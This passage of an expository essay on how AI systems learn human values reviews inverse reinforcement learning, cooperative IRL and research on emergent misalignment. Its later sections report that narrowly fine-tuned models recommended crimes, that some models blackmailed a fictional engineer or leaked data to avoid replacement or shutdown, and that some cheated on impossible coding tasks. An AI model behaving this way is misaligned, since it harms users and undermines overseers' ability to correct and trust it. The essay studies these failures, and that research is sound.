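Ten tasks would need at least nine such connections. If the assistant knows how she trades driving against work and work against family, it can calculate how she trades driving against family, provided the rates stay constant.

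Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) describe a more systematic approach in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that a person's reward in each task is the sum of a task reward, which the program knows, and a private reward, which stays the same across tasks and covers things like her health and moral principles. For example, a car might earn known points for parallel parking, while its owner also wants it not to box in the neighbours.

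The experimenter offers a bonus or penalty for each state and sees whether the person still chooses it. One task can test many states at once, as in Amin and Singh's scheme, which uses gambles instead. Each answer halves the range of possible values for a state, so seven tasks would be enough to estimate the private reward for every state to within 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values are all in the units of the task reward, so they can be compared directly.

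If nobody can choose the tasks, the program can still learn from its mistakes. Amin and colleagues prove that the number of serious mistakes grows no faster than d² · log(d/ε), where d is the number of features and ε is the largest loss the person will tolerate. This limit holds for any number of tasks, but only if the person notices each serious mistake and demonstrates what she would have done. With ten times as many features, the limit grows slightly more than a hundredfold.

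The approach also needs a task reward that means the same thing to a person in every situation. Even money, the obvious candidate, may not meet this requirement. A woman who would work late for £100 might refuse to name any price for missing her daughter's wedding, and might think less of anyone who asked for one.

### When a fixed sum gives the wrong answer

Even if an assistant weights each reward correctly, adding the rewards up can go wrong, because many small gains can outweigh one severe loss. A plan that scores +1 on nine rewards and −8 on the tenth totals +1, so it beats a plan that scores 0 on everything. If the tenth reward measures whether anyone gets hurt, most people would choose the plan that scores 0.

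*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) proposes transforming rewards before adding them, so that improving an unacceptable score counts for more than improving a good one. This seems closer to how people think. But it requires knowing which scores are unacceptable, and IRL doesn't provide this because it leaves each reward's zero point undetermined. Someone would have to provide a threshold for each reward as well as an exchange rate.

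Values can also interact. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) considers a language model whose answers should be both helpful and harmless. A separate reward model estimates each property, but whether an answer has both may depend on how the two interact. If half of a model's answers are helpful and half are harmless, the share that are both could be anything from none to half.

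The same act can mean different things in different contexts. Hiding your plans from a friend is dishonest if you are selling her a car but kind if you are planning her birthday party. The weight a person gives each value can also change with context. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a driver might usually put efficiency first but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. They propose learning a separate set of weights for each context, which could work well if there are few contexts and a program can tell them apart.

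Other difficulties appear only when tasks conflict. Suppose an assistant has a complete record of how a nurse treats her patients and another of how she looks after her son. One night her son is ill and the ward is short of staff. Neither record shows what she would do when she can't meet both responsibilities.

Minor conflicts between work and family come up every week, and a program could learn a lot from how a hospital worker chooses between overtime and her child's school play. But it would need records of both her work and her family life, and hospital rotas show when she stayed late but not what she missed.

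### Deriving one value from another

All these proposals try to learn people's values by covering more and more of their behavior. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that this can't be enough, because people care about many things they never get a chance to act on. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem, and gives the example of valuing not having a scorpion in the bedroom without ever having had to run away from one.

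We can still be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either. None of us has watched him with scorpions. We assume that he cares about his health and work out the rest. De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines do the same, inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)·P(x | o) + V(¬x)·P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)·P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)·P(¬x | ¬o)]

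V(o) is how much a person values an outcome o in total, and r(o) is how much she values it for its own sake. The xᵢ are other outcomes that o affects, ¬ means "not", and P is how likely she believes things are. The impact is the difference she believes o makes to other things she cares about.

Suppose Miriam is considering a flu vaccine. Having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. Its impact is the rise in her expected value from −10 to −4, which is 6. If a sore arm from the vaccine is worth −1 to her, she values being vaccinated at 5. If she learns she is already immune, the impact falls to 0 and she values being vaccinated at −1.

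De Font-Reaulx argues that an IRL program that observes Miriam getting vaccinated might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. If the decision problem continued into the winter and included the flu, IRL could instead attribute her choice to avoiding the flu. But the criticism applies to a reward learned from a task that ends at the clinic. An assistant that kept using this reward might continue booking vaccinations for Miriam after she became immune.

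This approach would also make the exchange-rate problem much smaller. If Miriam wants vaccines, seat belts and clean water because they protect her health, her beliefs about their effects determine how she trades them against each other. The program would need separate exchange rates only for the things she values for their own sake.

### Values that nothing else explains

The fewer such things there are, the smaller the problem gets. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises for the sake of his health, and wants health because sickness is painful. If you ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. In the formula, his hatred of pain belongs in r(o). A program can't get it by value-to-value inference, so it would have to learn it from his behaviour or words, or assume that he is like other people.

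That assumption works well for pain, which is why the scorpion is an easy case, but less well for values that vary from person to person. De Font-Reaulx lists freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and Liverpool scoring among the things people value. A program couldn't infer from a woman's health or income that she supports Liverpool and not Everton. Given that fact, it could infer that she would prefer Everton to lose on the last day of the season, but it would have to learn the loyalty itself some other way.

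De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex. The argument shows that many values are means to something else, and that people use this fact to predict each other. But it doesn't show that people have few values that are ends in themselves. The paper includes no experiments.

Values that rest on false beliefs raise a different problem. Suppose a man gets 3 points of enjoyment from smoking and believes it does him no harm, so he values it at 3. If smoking actually raises his risk of an illness worth −100 by 20 percentage points, the same formula with accurate beliefs gives it a value of −17. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which of these values an AI should serve.

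The formula at least shows the conflict, which a reward that just assigned 3 points to smoking would hide. An assistant could then tell him about the risk and see whether he changes his mind. This is harder when someone has based much of their life on the belief. If a woman prays, fasts and gives to charity because she believes God wants her to, an assistant that recalculated her values without that belief might discard most of what matters to her.

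Something valued as a means can also come to be valued for its own sake. In an online discussion, *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one participant gave the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which judged positions with a function of 8,000 parts. Someone who lost the function could build another if they knew its aim was to win. The participant thought human values were similar details that could be rebuilt from an underlying goal. Another replied that if Deep Blue had come to love those 8,000 parts for their own sake, losing them would be a disaster for it, whatever its programmers had wanted.

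The reply seems right about people. Someone may take up running to lose weight and still love it years after she stopped caring about her weight. A program that calculated the value of running from her original goal would recommend that she stop.

### Whether value has a simple core

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky argues that there are many such ends and that no simple principle generates them. He quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of more than thirty things that people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, friendship, beauty, freedom and adventure.

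Yudkowsky contrasts values with factual reasoning, which does have a simple core. The same basic methods of weighing evidence that helped our ancestors find fruit and avoid snakes later let people discover general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well on several problems may still go wrong on a very different one. On this view, success on varied moral tasks is much weaker evidence of how an AI will do on the next task than success on varied factual tasks.

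Yudkowsky also thinks value is fragile, so a description of human values that leaves out one part might lose nearly everything we care about. For example, an AI could get every aspect of a good life right except that someone has to be conscious to experience it. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a related view, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value of the best ones.

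One argument for the thesis is that most long strings of data can't be compressed into a short rule, so we shouldn't expect human values to be compressible. This argument is weak because human values aren't a random string. Evolution and culture produced them, and those processes could have left plenty of regularities. Frankena's list is better evidence, but thirty or so ends is not very long for a program that already has the concepts. If the weights on those ends stayed fixed, the program would need only about thirty of them. The number of ends becomes a serious problem if the weights depend on context.

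The thesis is also about an AI that gets no further information from people after its designers finish it, so it doesn't rule out learning values. Yudkowsky thinks complex values make some form of value learning necessary, but warns that the data may leave important parts of those values ambiguous.

The essay's most useful contribution here is a test for whether people want one thing only as a means to another, which is to ask whether they would still want the first if they could get the second some other way. Miriam wants a vaccine only as a means, because if someone offered her a better way to avoid flu, she would take it and not miss the injection. Giving people a little more freedom often makes them happier, but a powerful machine designed only to make people happy could stimulate their brains directly and leave them with no freedom at all. Most people would object, which suggests that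 they don't want freedom only because it makes them happy.

Records of everyday tasks rarely contain this test, because freedom and happiness usually occur together, as motorway miles and lorries did for the commuter. A person could settle the question by saying whether she would accept the brain stimulation, without having to try it first.

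## Language models trained on narrow examples and their wider behaviour

Training a language model on a single narrow task can change its answers to unrelated questions, for better or worse. By contrast, a program that uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to model how a person drives gets a reward function that applies only to driving. Anyone who wants broader values from it has to collect more reward functions and combine them.

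A developer first trains a language model to predict vast amounts of text, written by doctors, swindlers, comedians and teenagers. To do this well, the model has to learn how each kind of person tends to write. The developer then fine-tunes the model by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Fine-tuning makes answers like the examples more probable, which does not require inferring a reward function. Its effects can extend beyond the subject of the examples, because the same network produces the answers on every subject. If the examples resemble how a certain kind of character writes, fine-tuning may make the model write more like that character on every subject.

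### Insecure code and bad car advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer containing insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight questions selected by Betley's team were misaligned, compared with 6% of its answers to 48 questions the team had preregistered.

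As a control, the team also fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. So the result depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect answers in any of the subjects, but not after training on correct ones. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than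 cartoonishly wrong advice.

Wang and colleagues got similar results by rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for incorrect answers. A reward is a number and contains far less information than a written answer, so they took the result as a sign that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

### How reliable the effect is

Other models can show the effect more strongly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so developers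 could often avoid it by stopping training earlier.

Mixing in ordinary data also helps. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used ordinary chat for half of each training set, and only one of its six models became significantly misaligned, at 18%. The measurements are also not very reliable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the misalignment rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

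Repairing a misaligned model can look easier than it is. Wang and colleagues retrained the model they had trained on insecure code, using about 120 examples of secure code, and this cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice cut them to 0.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly fast recovery, but traces most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers. After the researchers removed that difference, their models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This is a reason to check whether length also explains Wang and colleagues' result, though it doesn't show that it does.

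Emergent misalignment is real but easy to miss or prevent. Success on a narrow task is therefore harder to interpret, because whether training has broad effects can depend on when training stopped or what else was in the data, as well as on how well the model learned the task.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Perhaps training on insecure code affects what a model says about dictators because training works like an inference about who wrote the examples. The table shows how this might work, using three kinds of author and invented numbers. Each kind's weight starts as its share of the original training text. Every insecure answer then multiplies that weight by the chance that such an author would write one.

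| Kind of author | Starting weight | Chance of an insecure answer | Weight after three examples | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful about everything | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | Under 1% |
| Malicious about everything | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 83% |
| Malicious only about code | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 17% |

Further examples would make the helpful author even less likely, but the second author would stay five times as likely as the third, because both write the same code and only the original text favours one over the other. If the code were for a security course, a helpful author would write it too, and the weights would hardly change.

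This is the same ambiguity as in the commuter example, where her behaviour could have come from either a dislike of motorways or a love of the river. Pretraining determines which interpretation a language model learns, and it is not necessarily the one the developer wanted.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. They searched for features that became more active after training on bad examples. The feature with the most influence on misalignment responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. These interventions are better evidence that the feature affects misalignment than a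 correlation would be. Some of the reasoning models also referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

Nadaf tested the idea in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. Before fine-tuning it on bad data, Nadaf gave the model identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The difference followed a similar pattern across four unrelated subjects. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding it to the model without this fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned.

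These results fit the persona explanation well, but removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which may be the only reason it avoided the broad effect. The security-course control also failed to reduce misalignment in Nadaf's model. The versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. If the broad effect came from an inference about the author's intentions, the rates should have been higher for the insecure code, although they are low and come from a single model.

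*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning causes misalignment by eroding the model's earlier safety training. But when Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, bad examples made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so erosion can't be the whole explanation.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations based on personas. It treats the effect as ordinary generalisation, which can be studied by measuring how similarly the original model processes the data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This may be compatible with personas, since a persona could be part of what makes two questions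 similar. Either way, how misalignment spreads depends on what the model learned before it saw the narrow examples.

### Narrow examples of good conduct

If training on bad advice about cars can make a model behave worse in general, training on good advice about health might make it behave better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with health conversations in which the model was rewarded for good conduct, then compared this model with one trained for the same amount on ordinary data alone.

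The model with the health data did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its average improvement across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. It did significantly worse on one evaluation.

In a version that covered twelve subjects, the researchers ran a control that kept the conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions. The control produced no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations, whereas rewarding good conduct improved seven. The gains therefore came from what the researchers rewarded and not just from the conversations. The better-behaved model refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the other model, but where both answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

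This is the strongest evidence here that good conduct can spread from one subject to others. But the training was narrow only in subject. Its designers chose fifteen traits to reward, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction, and each conversation came with criteria for a good response. Honesty already applies outside health, so teaching a model honesty through health conversations is a very different test from teaching it to load a dishwasher well.

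Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, used narrower data and asked what kind of good behaviour spread beyond the training examples. They started with a small model, Mistral 7B, which they had trained to be helpful but not safe. Over 90% of its responses to a safety test were unsafe. They then trained versions of it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safety responses to one type of harmful request, either for harassment or for illegal acts. Another model wrote the safety responses under one of four sets of principles: consequentialist, deontological (based on duties), virtue-ethical, or "subordinate" (deferring to humans).

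All eight narrow versions became much safer overall, and even the worst gave about 56 percentage points fewer harmful responses than the original. However, their ethical views differed. When tested on 360 ethical statements, the versions trained on consequentialist responses leaned towards consequentialism and those trained on deontological responses leaned towards duties, although they had been trained only to refuse bad requests. The subordinate versions took on their expected outlook less clearly.

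The safety rankings also changed with how varied the training examples were. The virtue-ethical model was safest after training on varied safety examples, but the consequentialist model was safest after training only on harassment examples. Someone who chose a set of principles by its results on familiar cases could have chosen the wrong one for unfamiliar cases.

### The same cheeses, different values

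The models in that experiment learned from examples that differed in wording and reasoning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on identical chats that expressed preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Each model had first trained on documents that explained these preferences. One set of documents explained them by the view that things should be affordable, and the other by a liking for American culture.

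Two models were trained on identical examples of cheese preferences, but on different documents tying those preferences to a broader value. The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The documents had less effect alone than with the cheese examples, so the examples strengthened the broader value. But the examples couldn't determine which value the model learned, because a third set of documents might have tied the same cheeses to a love of soft textures.

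Li and colleagues then ran a more serious test, in which a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by harmful means such as leaking data. They taught two models a document about self-preservation and why good ends don't justify such means, then trained them on examples of good conduct in ordinary conversations. Misaligned behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on examples that included written reasoning, without first teaching the document, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With enough of these examples, one of the models did as well as it had with the document, so teaching the document may mainly reduce how many examples a model needs.

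In tests, some of Anthropic's Claude models blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations much like those in the tests. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. The reasoning may not account for all of the further drop, because the instructions used to produce it also called for things like transparency and respect for rules.

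A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma and never had to resist temptation itself, worked as well as the largest set of near-copies of the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles. In another experiment, documents about those principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

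A good score on such a test can mislead, as two released models show. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on situations like the tests, had a blackmail rate close to zero. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the same kind of test without that training. Despite these similar scores, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those Sonnet 4.5 had trained on.

Training limited to health or harassment changed models' behaviour on many other subjects, so critics of the argument from narrow successes to broad values can't assume that what a model learns in one task will stay there. But the argument also requires the right values to spread, and success on the narrow task is poor evidence that they will, since a model can learn thrift or patriotism from the same examples about cheese. A better prediction would have to use what the model learned earlier and tests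 well outside the task.

### Writing the values down

Developers no longer rely on examples alone to teach models the behaviour they want. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version and is exploring new training methods.

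Anthropic rewrote its constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Fortune* described the new document as teaching the chatbot "how to think, not just what to do" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action.

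Li and colleagues started with five rules and added either explanations of the values behind them or more detailed sub-rules. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to excuse harm. In one model, the rate of such twisting fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with sub-rules.

A written document can specify which value the cheeses were supposed to illustrate, but only if people already know that value and write it down. It also leaves open how much weight to give many values. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's five values frequently conflict. Under the Spec, if someone is about to send an angry email that she will probably regret, the model should help her reconsider and then leave the decision to her. A model following that guidance could still have to judge how hard to press her.

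## Whether narrow learning could be enough

A machine may not need to learn broad human values to be useful and safe, even though one with its values written down still has to judge, for example, how hard to press someone who is about to send an angry email. Paul Christiano argued that narrow learning could take people much further than it first appears to, because they could keep working out the larger questions themselves.

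### Christiano's case for the narrow approach

Some goals are useful for almost anything else a person wants. Christiano's examples are staying in effective control of the AI systems she uses, acquiring resources and influence, and better understanding the world and her own wishes. A machine that learned these goals could use all its abilities to pursue them without settling how she should weigh her welfare against a stranger's, and whatever it acquired would stay under her control. It also wouldn't have to prepare for every new situation, since it could keep collecting data and asking her questions as things changed.

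Christiano also thought a machine could learn enough to guide deliberation. It can help a person think about what she would want for the distant future, even if it has no idea what the answer is. If she forgets an objection she meant to answer, the machine can correct that mistake without knowing what she ought to conclude, because the mistake goes against what she is trying to do at that moment. She could also have plenty of time, many advisers and automated tools. People could then define a good outcome as one she would judge good after all that thought.

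His remaining argument is that people with good assistants could form and carry out much more sophisticated plans than they can now. If so, help with short-term goals may be all they need, because they would use it to make better long-term plans.

Christiano granted the serious objection that a sufficiently capable machine will make much better long-term plans than people do, and people will want to use them. Suppose a machine proposes a thirty-year plan for a city's water supply that begins with closing a reservoir this spring. Engineers can check that the reservoir will close safely, but they may not be able to check whether closing it makes sense. They have to either trust that the machine is aiming at what they want over thirty years or reject a plan that may be far better than their own. A machine that only corrects mistakes they would recognise doesn't help much here. Christiano still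 expected narrow learning to make even superintelligent machines significantly easier to control, though he thought the relationship was poorly understood.

Deliberation also has a weakness, since people may deliberate safely only because of the limits they face. A man might want to make himself completely certain that God exists before he thinks any further about religion. He can't, and after more thought he is glad he couldn't. A machine that granted his wish would have followed his preferences about how to deliberate, but it would also have ended his deliberation about whether God exists.

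In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Christiano reported that Stuart Russell seemed to hold a similar view to his own. On this view, a machine should learn how people want to deliberate about morality and then carry out that deliberation, instead of learning their views on every hard question directly. Wei Dai worried that machines will be slow to help with this, because they have helped most with activities that people understand mathematically, such as chess, and nobody knows how to recognise a correct answer about their own values. Technology could then change the world faster than people work out what they want from it. Christiano accepted this might happen, but expected philosophical mistakes to do only modest damage for some time.

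### A machine that knows it is unsure

Christiano's arguments all rely on a machine that keeps learning from people while it helps them. In standard IRL, by contrast, the machine watches, infers a reward and then acts on it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in this approach. First, the robot could adopt a person's reward as its own, so that after watching someone who wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get coffee for itself. Second, someone who simply makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. The robot would learn more if she showed it where the spare coffee is and it could ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

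They proposed a game with two players, a person and a robot, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the person wants, which only she knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates them as it sees what she does. Since both receive the same reward, the robot has a reason to find out what she wants, and she has a reason to teach it.

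In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. If she thinks only about her own turn, she makes two staples, and a robot using IRL makes another 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 points and gains 4.1, so her best demonstration differs from the one standard IRL assumes she will give.

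A robot that makes no allowance for teaching can be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, the shape she wants needs a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block either at the side or on top. Suppose the robot gives her shape a probability of 0.25. If she places a block at the side, an IRL robot that assumes she is perfectly rational raises this to:

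0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × ½) = 0.4

That is still below one half, so the robot builds the wrong shape, and no other move of hers would have prevented it. A robot that expects her to choose moves partly for what they communicate can treat the same block as a signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of problems, this lets the robot identify the right goal in a single step, as long as that goal is among its candidates.

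### What a question is worth

She could also tell the robot which shape she wants. The commuter example illustrates how useful a question can be. Watching the commuter on the old roads couldn't show whether she disliked motorways or liked the river view. Now that the bypass has opened, her car has three routes to choose from and assigns the two explanations equal probability.

| | She dislikes motorways | She likes the view | Average |
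|---|---|---|---|
| Back road | −20 | −10 | −15 |
| Motorway | −25 | −15 | −20 |
| Bypass | −17 | −17 | −17 |
| Best route if the car asks first | −17 | −10 | −13.5 |

If the car doesn't ask whether she likes the view, it should take the back road, which averages −15 points. If it asks, it can take the bypass when she says no and the back road when she says yes, which averages −13.5. Her answer is worth 1.5 points, or a minute and a half of her time, on the first morning alone. Before the bypass opened, her answer would have been worth nothing, because the back road was best either way.

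Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give a similar case. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she does so because she enjoys them more, an assistant should cook more vegetables, but if she wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. The assistant could find out which reason applies by asking her one question.

### Assistants that ask

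Until recently, researchers had tried cooperative IRL mostly in toy problems with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help a player build a house in Minecraft. The house had more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, and only the player could see the right one. The assistant learned from the player's actions, without asking questions. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

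With a simulated player, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the player's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3%. On average, real players rated the first assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, and an expert human helper 4.0.

This is good evidence that the approach can handle an enormous number of goals, but every one of those goals is to match a blueprint block by block. The assistant also needed a realistic model of how people build. Models that assumed near-optimal play predicted real players badly, so Laidlaw and colleagues combined planning with recordings of five people, a method that would be much harder to apply to a whole life.

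*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes another assistant that does ask questions, valuing them roughly as the commuter's car did. A language model lists several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks one only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. The assistant was tested in a simulated kitchen on simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. After learning from a few example users, it satisfied only 56% of new users' preferences, though a model fine-tuned for the task satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

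Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, tested their assistant on people. They trained a small language model by hiding details from descriptions of pictures and rewarding it for recovering them through questions to a simulated user. When it could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 78% of the details, compared with 28% before training. Without questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

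They then had 76 people describe pictures to the trained and untrained models over 456 rounds. The trained model produced images closer to the originals, although people answered an average of 2.8 questions per round, compared with 4.9 for the untrained model. Its questions were longer, but the rounds still took about a minute and a half less.

Models don't reliably ask at the right times without this kind of help. In the question-answering tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when they had more time to reason. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that, for models placing pieces according to a partner's instructions, the models' measured uncertainty was too weak a signal to trigger a question reliably.

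### When asking doesn't settle it

Cooperative IRL assumes that the true reward is on the robot's list of possible rewards. Suppose the commuter's real reason is that she hates driving near lorries, but the car has only two explanations, both wrong. If it asks whether she likes the view, she truthfully says no, and the car becomes certain of the other explanation. An open question, such as why she takes the back road, would work better if the car can add her answer to its list. Language models make this much easier than it was in 2016, but it still depends on somebody thinking to ask and on her thinking to mention the lorries.

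Answering questions also takes time. People in the picture study could answer up to fifteen questions per round but typically answered three, even when offered a bonus for good results. Thirty properties, with their pairs and triples, require 4,525 weights. At three questions per round, a person would need about 1,500 rounds to answer one question for each weight. An assistant can avoid most of these questions by asking only about what matters for the task at hand, which is a point in favour of narrow learning.

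A harder problem is that people may not know the answer. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences are often uncertain or still developing when they delegate a task. The Minecraft players had a blueprint in front of them, and the people in the picture study could look at the picture whenever they liked, but a woman deciding whether to have a child has nothing similar to consult. If an assistant asks how much she would mind giving up her evenings, she may form an opinion on the spot, and different wording might have produced a different one.

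Armstrong also worried that a machine might push people towards convenient answers. If it counts whatever the commuter says as what she wants, it gains by getting her to say she wants something easy. Christiano replied that this shouldn't happen if the machine treats her values as settled before it acted, and her answers as evidence about them. If it takes into account that it forced an answer, that answer gives it no evidence about her values. This seems right for her taste in roads. It is less reassuring about parenthood, where what she wants may really change, possibly in part because of an assistant's advice.

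### Learning means without ends

A different problem for Christiano's argument about instrumental goals is that a machine can mistake a means for an end. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly confusing the two can lead to the worst possible outcome. To adapt their example, suppose a woman hates queueing (−1 a day) but loves concerts (+100 each). After each concert, she has about 100 ordinary days, worth 0, before she can queue for the next. If she queues for one day each time, she averages nearly 1 point a day.

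Suppose her assistant has learned a reward that is correct except that it gives queueing +5, because she so often chooses to queue. Going to concerts then earns about 1 point a day and staying in the queue earns 5, so the assistant would keep her in the queue forever. Common methods of learning from people's comparisons can produce this mistake, because people prefer situations that lead to good things later, and the methods treat that preference as a liking for the situations themselves.

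She would complain, and an assistant that listened would let her out. But this works only if she can still correct it. A machine also needs some idea of what a means is for, or it may keep pursuing that means after it stops helping, such as by vaccinating Miriam when she is already immune.

Some researchers have tried to help people without learning their goals at all. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant using empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens later. The assistant writes the predictable next stretch of a program and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make, without trying to infer what the program is for. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to a strong alternative, and they accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The study is small, but it supports Christiano's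 claim that AI can give useful help before anyone has an account of what people ultimately want.

But helping one person can reduce another's control. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, 2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds where boxes could block the way. Assistants trained to help the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. The assistants' objective didn't include the bystander, and how much weight it should give the bystander is a question about fairness.

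### Whether effective control is a narrow concept

If people can always correct a machine, many of its other mistakes are less serious. So it matters a lot whether a machine could learn "effective control" as a narrow task.

Some of what a machine needs to learn looks narrow. For example, it shouldn't disable its off switch, hide records from its owner or take irreversible steps without asking. Engineers can write tests for these behaviors without taking a view about friendship or justice.

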